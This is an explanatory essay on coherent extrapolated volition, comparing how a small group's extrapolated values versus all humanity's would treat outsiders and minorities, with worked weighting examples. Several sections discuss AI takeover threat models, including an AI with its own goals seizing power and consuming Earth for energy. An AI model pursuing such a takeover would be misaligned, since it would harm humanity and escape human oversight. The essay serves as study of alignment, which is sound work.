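# Coherent extrapolated volition and the people outside the group: weak respect, equal rights and the protection of minorities

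## What is coherent extrapolated volition, and how did this question arise?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a superintelligent AI should do with its power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), put it forward in 2004. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and were closer to the people they wish to be, and would act where those wishes agree. Its builders would still have to choose whose wishes it works from. They could choose only a smaller group that they trust, but everyone else would then depend on how the group's members felt about them. Even if the builders included all of humanity, a majority might want things that are bad for a minority.

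Yudkowsky chose this indirect route because he distrusted lists of principles, including any he might write himself. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and a machine given only ten of them would be indifferent to the rest. The list might also be mistaken, and its author could not take it back. Yudkowsky therefore looked for a procedure that would refer moral questions back to people in a way that could correct the programmers' errors.

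### Decisions and volitions

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) introduces its central idea with a man named Fred, who faces two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B. A helper who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A does what he asked without helping him, because he would be disappointed and wish he had chosen differently.

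Here a single fact separates the real Fred from the Fred who chooses well, so an observer can simply say that Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky then makes the case harder by supposing that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asking what program he would write for a superintelligent AI. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible futures would also produce different Freds, who would write different programs. Yet his present wishes still matter. Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

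The AI needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic", to get from the present Fred to his extrapolated volition. The dynamic takes in what the AI knows about Fred's mind and the world, and produces an account of what Fred would want. Calling a procedure "extrapolated volition" doesn't guarantee that it does this correctly. Yudkowsky notes that a programmer could give that name to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves.

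Yudkowsky describes the quality of an extrapolation with three measures, which he admits are ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute, his volition about the banana is spread out. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would readily accept a short-distance volition once it was explained. He would need long education and argument before a medium-distance volition seemed obvious in retrospect, and he would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

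Yudkowsky allows only short-distance extrapolation between human beings. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should drop the matter, because people are bad at predicting one another's considered wishes and too ready to interfere for someone else's good. Yudkowsky permits an AI to go further because it would have different abilities and need different precautions. For example, when spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down.

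Distance matters a good deal for the protection of minorities. Most people who despise a minority today would not readily agree that they really wish to respect it. Anyone who expects extrapolation to produce that respect is relying on medium-distance volitions, and therefore on predictions that those people would at first reject.

### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky defines the CEV of humankind, in what he calls poetic terms, as what we would want if four things about us were different. He gives each of the four a short phrase and explains the phrases separately.

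*Knew more* covers the case of the boxes. The AI replaces false beliefs with true ones and asks what the person would then choose.

*Thought faster* covers conclusions that a person would reach with more time. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see and prefer a simpler method. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to include thinking better, but warns that the distance from the present person grows as the improved mind becomes harder for that person to understand.

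The clause *were more the people we wished we were* deals with desires that a person has but would rather not have. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. An AI able to inspect Fred's mind finds that Fred hates Steve and made up the justification afterwards. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a proper reason to kill, that he hopes one day to be free of hatred, and that this hope would deepen over the years. If his hatred were reduced, Fred would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition, and classes this as a medium-distance judgement. Steve's safety in the example depends on Fred's own moral beliefs, so the same reasoning would not apply if Fred had examined his hatred and approved of it.

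The phrase *had grown up farther together* brings in other people. People change through contact with one another, and Yudkowsky hoped that a simulated history of such contact would include the social forces that make them kinder. He did not want the AI to model the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. Anyone proposing to extrapolate only a small group has to decide who takes part in this shared history. Yudkowsky writes of extrapolating himself as he would be had he grown up farther together with humanity, and treats including all the world in the extrapolation as a further step. An AI might thus imagine a person maturing among billions of others but consult only that person's wishes, so that the others would influence the result without having a say in it.

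Under the definition, the AI should leave options open where people's extrapolated wishes diverge because humanity has yet to make some decision. It may act where the wishes cohere, which for Yudkowsky means strong agreement that is not cancelled by strong disagreement. The definition's last two phrases apply people's wishes to the procedure itself. Their volitions should reflect only the desires they would want included, and the procedure should be interpreted as they would wish, even if they would wish to replace it entirely.

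A later article on the AI alignment website Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, limits the individual part to knowing more, considering more arguments, and having greater self-knowledge and some added self-control. It leaves out growing up together. This could matter to people outside a chosen group, because growing up together is the condition that puts insiders in imagined contact with them.

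### A starting point and a final check

Yudkowsky calls CEV an *initial dynamic*, the first procedure that the programmers install, and did not intend it as a permanent government. Its main task is to find out what procedure people would want in its place, which might be another way of extrapolating volitions, a legislature, a constitution, or no AI at all. The programmers would then not need to get everything right, as long as the first version worked well enough to identify a better one.

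He arrived at this view partly while writing. The essay opens with a prediction that its contents, current in May 2004, would stay reasonably up to date until late June, followed by a note that they lasted two days. He had been confusing CEV as a pleasant arrangement to live under with CEV as a means of choosing an arrangement, and the two purposes call for different designs. His first draft made the AI's freedom to act depend on how much people's volitions agreed. He now feared that this rule would entrench itself, because people who must compromise on everything must also compromise on whether to stop compromising. He reclassified the rule as something a later procedure might adopt, and added that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005. This revision has a drawback for minorities, because an agreement strong enough to rewrite the initial dynamic can also rewrite any protection it gave them.

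The procedure could run exactly as designed and still produce something terrible. Yudkowsky considers appointing a *Last Judge*, an unusually tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it and answer only yes or no, with no power to edit the result. He writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." A programmer who adjusted the outcome until it looked right would, in his view, be taking over the world, whereas one who declined to go ahead would leave humanity no worse off than before.

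He was unsure whether the check was wise. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended but recoil from interracial marriage and veto the later society because of it. Some feature of any much better future would probably shock people today in the same way. Arbital gives a similar example, in which ancient Greeks inspect their own CEV and are dismayed to find no glorious deaths in battle. But if they virtuously decline to look, a fault in their design may turn their world into paperclips. One suggested arrangement puts the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing that could tempt them to meddle. Neither version requires the judge to belong to a minority or speak for one, so how well a Last Judge protects a minority depends on how well the judge recognizes harm to it.

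Arbital calls the set of people whose volitions the AI extrapolates the *extrapolation base*. The rest of the argument depends on who is in it. Yudkowsky's base is all living humans, about six billion when he wrote, including infants and people who have never heard of AI. They might later decide to add chimpanzees. A person in the base is an insider, and anyone else is an outsider. CEV(humanity) means the result of extrapolating all living people, and CEV(group) means the result of extrapolating a smaller set.

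In the later Arbital account, CEV is a more distant aim, to be attempted with a very advanced AI only once its builders are extremely confident that they can align it, that is, make it reliably pursue the goal they intend. An AI that carries out CEV would act on its own, with no fixed end to its task, and even a phrase such as "know more" hides difficult judgements about value. Arbital therefore recommends that the first such AI perform a limited task that removes the immediate danger. CEV would be a target for the second AI, and the people involved could agree on that target in advance.

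### The exchange of 2012

Eight years after the essay, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute. His first objection, which the LessWrong forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* set out for separate debate, was that an artificial general intelligence built to maximize a "Friendly" utility function, a formal goal that its makers believed to be good for humanity, would be extraordinarily dangerous. Karnofsky granted for the sake of argument that the Institute might succeed in building a vastly superior intelligence, and he was worried about what would happen afterwards.

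In May 2012, the argument on LessWrong moved from whether such a goal was safe to whose values it would include. One contributor argued that many people are hostile to women's rights and homosexuality as a basic value, which more information would not change. If so, CEV(humanity) might include that hostility. Another doubted that the volitions of all humanity would agree on anything of interest, and expected that a team able to build the AI would rather extrapolate its own volition.

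An optimistic commenter replied that it mattered less than it seemed whose volition was extrapolated. The AI team's members care what happens to humanity, so any extrapolation of them that worked at all would capture that concern. Even if the rest of humanity wanted something very different, the team's CEV would include some respect for those wishes. On this view, the team could extrapolate only itself, or even a single person, and still expect a result that respected everyone. The commenter thought this safer than starting with billions of people, some of whom might hold dangerous ideologies that survived extrapolation.

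The sceptic who answered agreed that a small trusted team was the safer base, but asked why it would be safer if CEV(group) and CEV(humanity) would come out much alike. Preferring the team seemed to imply a fear that humanity's volition would contain something repugnant that the team's would not. The sceptic concluded that the team's respect for the rest of humanity would be much weaker than the equal rights, possibly settled by majority vote, that people would have under CEV(humanity).

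The charge of inconsistency does not quite hold. A small group might be safer to extrapolate simply because the calculation has fewer ways to go wrong, even if a perfect calculation would give the same answer for both bases. The conclusion about outsiders does not depend on this charge. Under CEV(group), an outsider's wishes count only through the insiders' concern for that person, which may be strong, slight or absent. The procedure sets no minimum for this *derived respect*.

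The other half of the comparison is less secure, because "equal rights" conflates two kinds of protection. CEV(humanity) gives each person an *equal say* by including every volition in the calculation on the same terms. A *right*, in the sense that matters to a threatened minority, is a limit on what may be done to a person that other people's wishes cannot outweigh. The sceptic had already raised the possibility that 99% of people might agree to kill the remaining 1%, even though the victims would have had an equal say.

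The two questions are therefore what outsiders would get from a group's CEV and what minorities would get from humanity's. The first depends on which outsiders the group's members care about and how much they would give up for them. The second depends on what the majority would want after extrapolation and how the AI weighs those wishes against the objections of the people who would suffer from them. A favourable answer to one does not settle the other, because an outsider whom a small group cares about deeply could be safer than an insider whom most of humanity wishes to harm.

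## Would a trusted group's volition respect everyone else, and how much would that be worth?

The optimistic commenter of 2012 expected a decent group's CEV to contain two kinds of concern for outsiders. The members would want outsiders to live well by the members' own standards, for example without anyone being stoned to death. They would also want to respect what outsiders would want on reflection. The commenter thought these concerns would conflict only if CEV had basically failed.

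Concern for outsiders' welfare could conflict with respect for their wishes. Suppose the insiders believe that a strict religion makes its followers miserable, and the followers would keep it even after full reflection. An AI acting on concern for their welfare would wean them off it, while one acting on respect for their wishes would leave them alone. If the insiders' respect for other people's volitions is strong enough, their CEV will have the AI consult everyone, and the outcome will be close to CEV(humanity). One defender of CEV expects an extrapolation of his own brain to give the same final answers as an extrapolation of all humanity, because he would want other minds taken into account and because the universe is rich enough to satisfy his selfish desires almost immediately. If the insiders care mainly about welfare, outsiders become something like wards, whom the AI treats kindly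 but may overrule for their own good.

Some LessWrong contributors turned the optimist's claim into a general rule that a builder's own extrapolated volition would already act on any good reason he has for including other people. It would include them to exactly the degree he would want, so adding them by hand could only make the result worse by his standards. The rule assumes that the AI would carry out either version equally well. Even if that is true, the rule reassures only the builder, because outsiders are worried about his wishes deciding how far they are included. Another contributor noted that members of any small sect could reason in the same way, and that everyone outside the sect would then have good cause to fear for their lives. Arbital says that people who extrapolate only their friends are being jerks to everyone else.

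### If the group is safer, must the results differ?

The sceptic objected that a small base could be safer only if its CEV differed from humanity's. The optimist replied by imagining two starting points. An AI built on the values of humane, forward-looking people would be friendly enough, even before any extrapolation, to look for better ways of extrapolating. An AI built on the values of religious fanatics might be an angry, punishing god with no interest in going further. An ideal process should reach the same good values from either start, but the programmers may not have the ideal process, and an AI running a poor one could do terrible things if it started from the wrong people's values.

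The reply offers outsiders less than it seems to, because the safety of a small base and the convergence of the final results hold in different circumstances. If the process is perfect and everyone's values converge, the choice of base makes no difference, so a small one is no safer. If the process is imperfect, a small base may well be safer, but the result will stay closer to what the insiders value today, and outsiders will depend on how the insiders feel about them now.

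The sceptic also doubted that even an ideal process would lead everyone to the same values, and thought it wishful to suppose that all humans, once wiser, would embrace the ones he and the optimist already held. If one procedure made everyone converge on those values, it should be possible to design another that made them converge on different ones. He also pointed out that a small, like-minded group would agree on more questions, so its CEV would more easily reach the level of consensus the AI required. He counted this as an advantage, which it is for the insiders, but it also means that the AI would act more often, with fewer people in the base likely to object on behalf of outsiders.

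### Ten insiders and eight billion outsiders

A small calculation shows how much derived respect might be worth. Suppose each of ten insiders gives weight 1 to their own good, 0.1 to each other insider's good and 0.001 to each outsider's good, and the AI adds up these weights. An insider's good then counts for 1.9 (1 from themselves and 0.1 from each of nine colleagues), while an outsider's good counts for 0.01 (0.001 from each of the ten insiders). CEV depends on agreement, not just addition, but the ten have the same attitude to outsiders, so addition is a fair approximation here.

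The division of resources depends on how much good an extra unit does. Suppose first that value is logarithmic, so that doubling a person's resources does them the same amount of good whether they are rich or poor. If *w* is a person's weight and *x* their resources, the AI maximizes the sum of *w* log *x* over all people, with total resources fixed. The sum is largest when *w*/*x* is the same for everyone, so each person's share is proportional to their weight.

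Each insider therefore gets 190 times as much as an outsider. But the weights of the eight billion outsiders add up to 80 million, while those of the insiders add up to 19, so the outsiders together receive almost everything. Each outsider gets almost the same share as if everyone counted equally. A tiny regard for each stranger is therefore enough, provided it applies to every one of them.

If value is linear, so that a unit does the same good whoever receives it, the AI should give every unit to someone with the highest weight. The insiders then get everything, however many outsiders there are.

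A mixture of the two may be more realistic. The insiders might have ambitions with no natural limit, such as filling galaxies with art, while the outsiders want ordinary comforts that do them less good the more they have. The AI would then supply each outsider until one more unit did that person only 190 times as much good as it would do an insider, and give everything left over to the insiders. Extra galaxies would not increase what each outsider receives, which might be generous or small depending on how quickly the benefits diminish.

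The logarithmic result also changes sharply if the insiders care about outsiders as a group rather than one by one. Suppose each insider gives a weight of 0.01 to all outsiders together, regardless of their number. The ten insiders' weights then add up to 0.1 for outsiders and 19 for insiders. Outsiders together get about 0.5% of the total, and each gets 6.5 × 10⁻¹³ of the total, or 1/191 of their earlier share. Psychologists can measure whether people's regard for strangers grows with the number of strangers, which matters more here than the exact size of the weights.

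| Insiders' concern for outsiders | How resources turn into value | All insiders get | All outsiders get | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 for each outsider | Logarithmic | 0.00002% | 99.99998% | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.001 for each outsider | Linear | 100% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.01 for all outsiders together | Logarithmic | 99.5% | 0.5% | 6.5 × 10⁻¹³ |

### What a small share could buy

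In today's economy, the share in the last row would leave an outsider destitute. If we round annual world output to $100 trillion, that share comes to $65 a year.

A superintelligent AI might have far more to distribute. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, according to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024). If the AI captured all of the Sun's light, one outsider's share would equal about a seven-hundredth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That is more than eleven million times what each person would get if Earth's sunlight were divided equally among eight billion people. If the AI had 1.5 trillion stars, several times the usual estimates for the Milky Way, the same share would give each outsider the output of a whole star.

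In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom use this kind of abundance to argue for compromise. They consider a future in which machine minds can turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the machine minds, and splitting it so that the machine minds get 99.99% and humans keep 0.01%. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, would find the split about 99.99% as good as giving everything to the machines. An ordinary human might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because 0.01% of such a future would still be vast wealth. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that both sides should want to make the split more likely and the two extremes less likely.

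The outsiders in the last row of the table get about fifty times that 0.01%, so the argument seems to apply here too. But some of Shulman and Bostrom's reasons for the compromise are strategic, and those weaken once a group controls the AI and has nothing to fear from anyone else. The group's remaining reasons are moral, such as doubt about its own values. The paper warns that dividing resources by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to a party that cares about the vulnerable and wants to help them whether or not they can bargain. Derived respect relies on insiders of that kind.

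An outsider's share also depends on the number of claimants. Shulman and Bostrom describe a basic income shared equally between humans and digital minds that can copy themselves quickly. As the copies multiplied, the payment could fall below what a human needs to live. Outsiders' shares could shrink in the same way if the insiders chose to create new minds. If they created eight trillion, each weighted like an existing outsider, every outsider's share in the logarithmic case would fall about a thousandfold, even though nobody cared less about the outsiders than before.

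*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper conflates two ways of outweighing humans. One being may benefit more from resources than any human does, or many beings may outweigh humans by number alone. The distinction also matters for the ten insiders. Each insider outweighs any single outsider by 190 to 1, but the outsiders together can outweigh all the insiders by about four million to 1.

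### Would even a trillionth be enough?

A harder case is one in which an AI with its own goals has taken power from humans. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued over this case in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Christiano observed that humans care a little about what powerless creatures want, and estimated that we would collectively spend well over a millionth of our resources on it. An AI might need only a trillionth of its resources to make life good for a weak species it came across. He saw little reason to be confident that an AI would care less than that, though he still thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

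Christiano's trillionth was for a whole species. Even in the last row of the table, the fraction that the ten insiders spend on outsiders is about five billion times as large. If he is right about what a trillionth could do, a human group with any steady concern for the rest of humanity could easily provide for it.

Yudkowsky rejects the argument that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap to light the Earth by giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and notes that Arnault would say no. The comparison is a little unfair to Arnault, because giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost more than three times his fortune, whereas a single gap would light the whole planet. But the main point stands, since greater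 wealth makes a kindness a smaller sacrifice without giving its owner a reason to be kind. The gap would also take about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output, so an AI willing to give up only Christiano's trillionth would need the output of hundreds of stars before that share was enough to light the Earth.

Sparing people may also mean giving up more than their share of the energy suggests. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI would not leave Earth alone and mine asteroids instead, partly because using Earth would be faster. Burning a square metre of the biosphere would yield about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, by a figure he gives from memory. An AI that started sooner could reach galaxies that would otherwise recede beyond its range. An AI serving a small group with unlimited ambitions would have the same incentive not to spare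 outsiders, because they live on the planet where its expansion begins.

Soares disagreed with Christiano mainly about what form the caring would take. Soares said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that also led the fish to "ascend" and learn the meaning of friendship. Someone who cares about weaker creatures may therefore prefer to improve them. Even an honest attempt to grant their wishes could go badly, because creatures given power before wisdom can ruin themselves, as teenagers might if they could permanently commit to their current philosophies.

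Christiano replied that most people who found their help unwelcome would try to help in some other way. He added that attempts to respect someone's wishes often include respect for their autonomy, so a helper would not need to extrapolate anyone's volition just to avoid killing everyone. Another participant pointed out that a helper who feared doing damage could leave the weaker creatures alone, and argued that doing right by someone means treating them in a way they would consider right.

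The reply is stronger for a human group than for an alien machine, since the insiders have lived among other people and know what it is like to resent unwanted help. But the reply still depends on the insiders caring about what outsiders want, and people can care about a creature without wanting it to continue to exist. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* loathed factory farming and would have spent a large part of his resources to end it, yet he would not have minded a future with no chickens.

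Another commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness should not also have a trillionth part of other human traits, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering or exercising arbitrary power over people. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflicted with what they wanted. He was arguing only against the claim that it would not care about them at all. The commenter's question is more serious for outsiders, because plentiful resources do little to protect them against a wish to control them.

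### Wishes about how outsiders live

Suppose all ten insiders faintly wish that outsiders would follow the insiders' customs, with strength 0.01 on a scale where a person's strongest wish is 1. Each insider has weight 1.9, so together their wish counts for 10 × 1.9 × 0.01, or 0.19. An outsider's full-strength wish to live differently counts for only 0.01. The insiders' wish therefore prevails over as many as 18 such outsiders and ties with 19. If everyone had weight 1, the insiders' wish would count for 0.1 and lose to a single outsider's, which would count for 1.

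This leaves small minorities exposed even when the insiders give separate weight to each outsider. Eight billion people who all objected would win easily, but a family, or the last dozen speakers of a language, would lose to a preference the insiders hardly notice.

The result is far worse if the insiders instead give a fixed weight to all outsiders together. Everyone outside the group then counts for a total of 0.1, which is less than the 0.19 that the faint wish still counts for. The ten insiders could make each outsider richer than anyone alive today and still overrule all eight billion of them about how to live.

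When the insiders and outsiders both want land or energy, the AI can find more of it, even around other stars. But more resources can't let a woman outside the group live both as she chooses and as the insiders prefer when the two conflict. She also can't pay the insiders to leave her alone if everything she owns comes from them. Moral philosophers call wishes like the insiders' *external preferences*, and some would not count them at all.

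The insiders might protect her for their own reasons. The optimist of 2012 offered non-interference as an example of a principle that would block a good deal of harm, and thought it much less controversial than transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits such as death. If all ten insiders also wished, with strength 0.02, that nobody should meddle in other people's lives, that wish would count for 0.38 and outweigh the other wish even if outsiders had no weight. Her freedom would then depend on the insiders' opinion about freedom, and her own objection would hardly affect the result.

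### How long the caring lasts

Derived respect lasts only as long as the insiders care about outsiders, and further reflection could weaken that care even in people who meant well throughout. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the exchange with Christiano that concern for existing creatures might not survive much further thought. A mind that began by caring about the people around it might come to care equally about all the minds that could exist, and then see no reason to favour those already alive. Habryka thought he might reach that view himself. He compared the change to people ceasing to worry about what the gods wanted, which didn't feel to them like a loss of compassion.

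Christiano did not believe that humans, given time to reflect, would collectively stamp out 99% of their kindness to existing beings. In the model, if the insiders' concern for each individual outsider fell by 99%, outsiders would still receive more than 99.99% of everything in the logarithmic case. If their concern for all outsiders as a group fell by 99%, each outsider's share of today's world output would drop from $65 a year to about 66 cents.

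Power might also change the insiders before they had reflected much. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares (2022) stresses that human kindness depends on many particular settings, including how long patience lasts, which kinds of cheating provoke people, and where tolerance ends and friendship begins, and he adds that power corrupts humans. Soares is arguing that an artificial mind would probably not share our version of niceness, but no human's kindness has been tested in the situation of a group that has just acquired a superintelligence. One of the 2012 commenters doubted that even a single person could be relied on here. He described himself as a coalition of competing parts whose agreements hold up well enough in everyday life but might break down once the parts realized that one of them could have its values imposed on the whole world.

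The programmers could try to prevent such changes by having the AI extrapolate the insiders' volition once and then keep to the result. That would preserve whatever concern for outsiders the insiders had at the time, along with any contempt. It would also abandon Yudkowsky's idea that the first procedure should be open to replacement. If the AI instead keeps consulting the insiders, or lets them replace the first procedure, they can later withdraw their concern without the outsiders having a vote.

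Shulman and Bostrom think ensuring this kind of stability is harder than describing a future in which both sides do well. The problem is how to stop one party from overriding the other's interests after the bargain, when humans are outnumbered and outpaced. One approach they suggest is to create a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and would design their successors to want the same. They compare this to the protection societies already give minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Outsiders could hope for similar protection from a group's AI, but only if the insiders cared enough at the start to build guardians they could not later dismiss.

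## Would extrapolating all of humanity give equal rights or only an equal say?

CEV(humanity) includes everyone alive, so no living person has to depend on the kindness of insiders. How much this helps a persecuted minority depends on what the AI does when the minority's wishes conflict with those of its persecutors.

### The 2004 rules for combining volitions

In Yudkowsky's scheme, a wish gains coherence as more people share it, and also as they hold it with stronger feeling or a more settled philosophy. It loses coherence as more people actively oppose it, although opposition matters less if the opponents contradict themselves. In his example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He gives no formula, but the simplest would multiply the number of people who hold a preference by its average strength. If the remaining 30% do not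 care, the 60% would then lose whenever their preference was, on average, less than a sixth as strong as that of the 10%.

He also expected hatreds to add up poorly. If Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, their wishes would cancel, as would those of Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hate each other. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes would reinforce each other, like the photons in a laser. This argument works for mutual hatreds between groups of similar size, but it is less reassuring for a small group that several larger ones all dislike, because dislikes with the same target also add up.

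Two further rules favour caution. Blocking agreement should be easier than creating it, and the AI should need much less agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow set of futures than to steer humanity into one. Warnings should also carry more weight than recommendations when the extrapolation is uncertain or reaches far from people's present views. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. The AI should not press cheesecake on people now, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

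These rules would protect a threatened minority well. Its members ask the AI only to rule out their own persecution, and their objection is strong and clear. Their persecutors want something specific to happen, which requires wider agreement. A small group might therefore have something close to a veto over what the AI did to it, though how close would depend on numbers the essay doesn't give.

### The rules become optional

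Yudkowsky withdrew these cautious rules before he had finished the essay because he feared they would become entrenched. He now thought that a "sufficiently strong win" should be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. The first version might still include the rules, but only if they did not obstruct the rewriting.

He does not say how strong a win would have to be. Elsewhere in the essay, he asks how accurately an AI could predict people without simulating them in such detail that the simulations became people themselves. He suggests that it might be good enough for writing the successor procedure if the AI were 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree on some proposition. He uses these figures to illustrate the precision of a forecast, not to propose 80% as a threshold. But he evidently did not think that the remaining fifth of humanity had to be won over first.

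In one of Yudkowsky's worst cases, which has the same proportions, only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice when extrapolated, and the rest are selfish. The selfish majority would not vote to harm itself, but it might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them, since only voters who cared about fairness would have a reason to object. It might also deprive the 20% of their say, or make sure that they grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

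If the 20% lost their say, they would become outsiders, with only whatever derived respect the 80% felt for them, which in this example is very little. CEV(humanity) therefore guarantees an equal say only in the first round.

Yudkowsky decided against starting by extrapolating each person separately and giving them their own wish. This would avoid a tyranny of the majority, but he thought nobody could undo it. People deciding together could later choose to separate, but people who started with separate volitions would have no way to redesign the rules between them, so any mistake the programmers had made in those rules would be permanent. He also worried that a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become a human adult, so an AI that extrapolated the baby alone might turn it into something its parents would not recognize as a person. He thought the other 95% of humanity might be right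 to overrule the baby. He accepted that he might later find himself among the 5% who reject all coercion, after giving up his one chance to free everybody from it.

Christian Rovner, a correspondent, told Yudkowsky that he was uncomfortable with this. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner believed in rights that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and that CEV turned those rights into a majority vote. He asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. "Not over me, but over themselves," Rovner answered. This seems right for most of the cases that worry minorities, since a group that wants to be safe from attack is not asking to decide how the majority lives. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner had chosen on everyone's behalf a procedure that lets individuals decide for themselves, and that a programmer can impose even libertarianism on humankind.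 For similar reasons, he would not write a bill of rights into the first version.

He was just as wary of giving some people more weight than others. When another correspondent suggested that a rare individual might have a better vision than the majority, he said he strongly disliked weighting volitions by wisdom and kindness because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". But he accepted that a majority of extrapolated volitions could adopt such a system.

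Equal weights are not obviously the neutral choice, either. A reader of the Arbital page imagined a rich woman who wants weights to follow people's current influence, an old-fashioned man who would include everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children who would include future generations. The reader added that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, and so seem a poor way to discourage them from fighting over the AI. But weights based on current influence would be much worse for most minorities, since persecuted people seldom have much influence.

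The 2004 essay gives members of a minority the same say in the first calculation as everyone else, including the programmers, but it gives them no rights. It does not specify how many people must agree before the AI acts, limit what the AI may do to those who disagree, or guarantee them a place in the second calculation. Yudkowsky says that he would refuse to help with certain things even if people coherently wanted them, and that a CEV could properly refuse too, but he describes this as one person's opinion. The only other protection is that the programmers or a Last Judge might look at the result and stop the AI.

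### How much agreement is enough?

The sceptic of 2012 saw a dilemma in choosing the missing threshold. If the AI requires very wide agreement, a few people who believe that death is good could prevent it from lengthening anyone's life. If it requires less, 99% of people might agree to kill the other 1% for fun and profit, and the AI would not object. A badly chosen threshold could even produce both failures on different questions. The programmers can't use CEV to choose the threshold, because the AI needs one before it can run for the first time. They could set a provisional threshold and let the AI revise it, but the sceptic feared that the threshold might drift until the AI either could not act at all or allowed everything.

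Some contributors to the discussion were not troubled by a high threshold and expected the AI to leave alone any matter on which people's values conflicted irreconcilably. Arbital describes a similar approach to questions on which volitions don't cohere. If people agree that they don't want a paperclip-making AI to eat them, but disagree about pizza toppings, a friendly AI should save them and let them choose their own toppings. This works for pizza because two people can order differently and both eat, but not for a disagreement about whether one of them should live.

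In *All of gRR's Comments + Replies*, the LessWrong commenter gRR would have been content with an AI that removed threats to humanity's existence and did nothing more until everybody's extrapolated volition agreed to it. A critic asked whether such an AI would stop a majority from murdering a minority. gRR said that it would not if the two groups were so different that humanity's common volition did not forbid the killing, and asked on what moral grounds it could intervene. The critic suggested libertarianism or most forms of utilitarianism. gRR disliked the outcome but preferred it to an AI that imposed either group's values on the other.

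That answer treats the wish to kill and the wish to stay alive as rival values of the same kind. If 80% of people want to kill the other 20%, an AI that stops them imposes on the 80% but leaves them free to do almost everything else, while an AI that lets them proceed allows the 20% to lose their lives and all their freedom.

gRR thought that the case would never arise, because people need only so much land, energy or money, and nobody's extrapolated volition would want to kill for more. The critic replied that people could exchange most resources for more time alive, which they might want without limit. If gRR was right about human nature, the minority would be safe, but its safety would come from the majority's good character, and the requirement of unanimity would have contributed nothing.

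Another contributor argued that an AI can never do nothing, because standing aside favours whoever is already stronger. Suppose some people want a group dead. An AI that stands aside favours the group if it can defend itself, but favours its persecutors if the group is weak and persecuted.

gRR suggested that people who wanted more from an AI could build a second one, which the first would leave alone unless everyone came to agree that the second was bad. The critic pointed out that, to remain able to stop the second AI, the first would have to watch everything and prevent any other AI from becoming as strong as itself. A persecuted minority could then never build a protector powerful enough to be sure of saving it, an obstacle that an ordinary bystander would not create. Its persecutors could manage with ordinary weapons, which the first AI would permit.

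Unanimity is also easier to reach if fewer people have to agree. gRR argued that some people might hold false beliefs that no amount of evidence or intelligence could shift. These people would have no defined extrapolated volition, so they would drop out of the calculation automatically. gRR doubted there were any such people, apart from the totally insane, but would have ignored them however many there were. The critic thought this might describe many millions of religious believers, who would have no vote and would have to rely on everyone else's concern for their welfare. A technical decision about what counts as a volition could therefore make people outsiders before the AI had compared anyone's wishes.

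### Four rules applied to a hundred people

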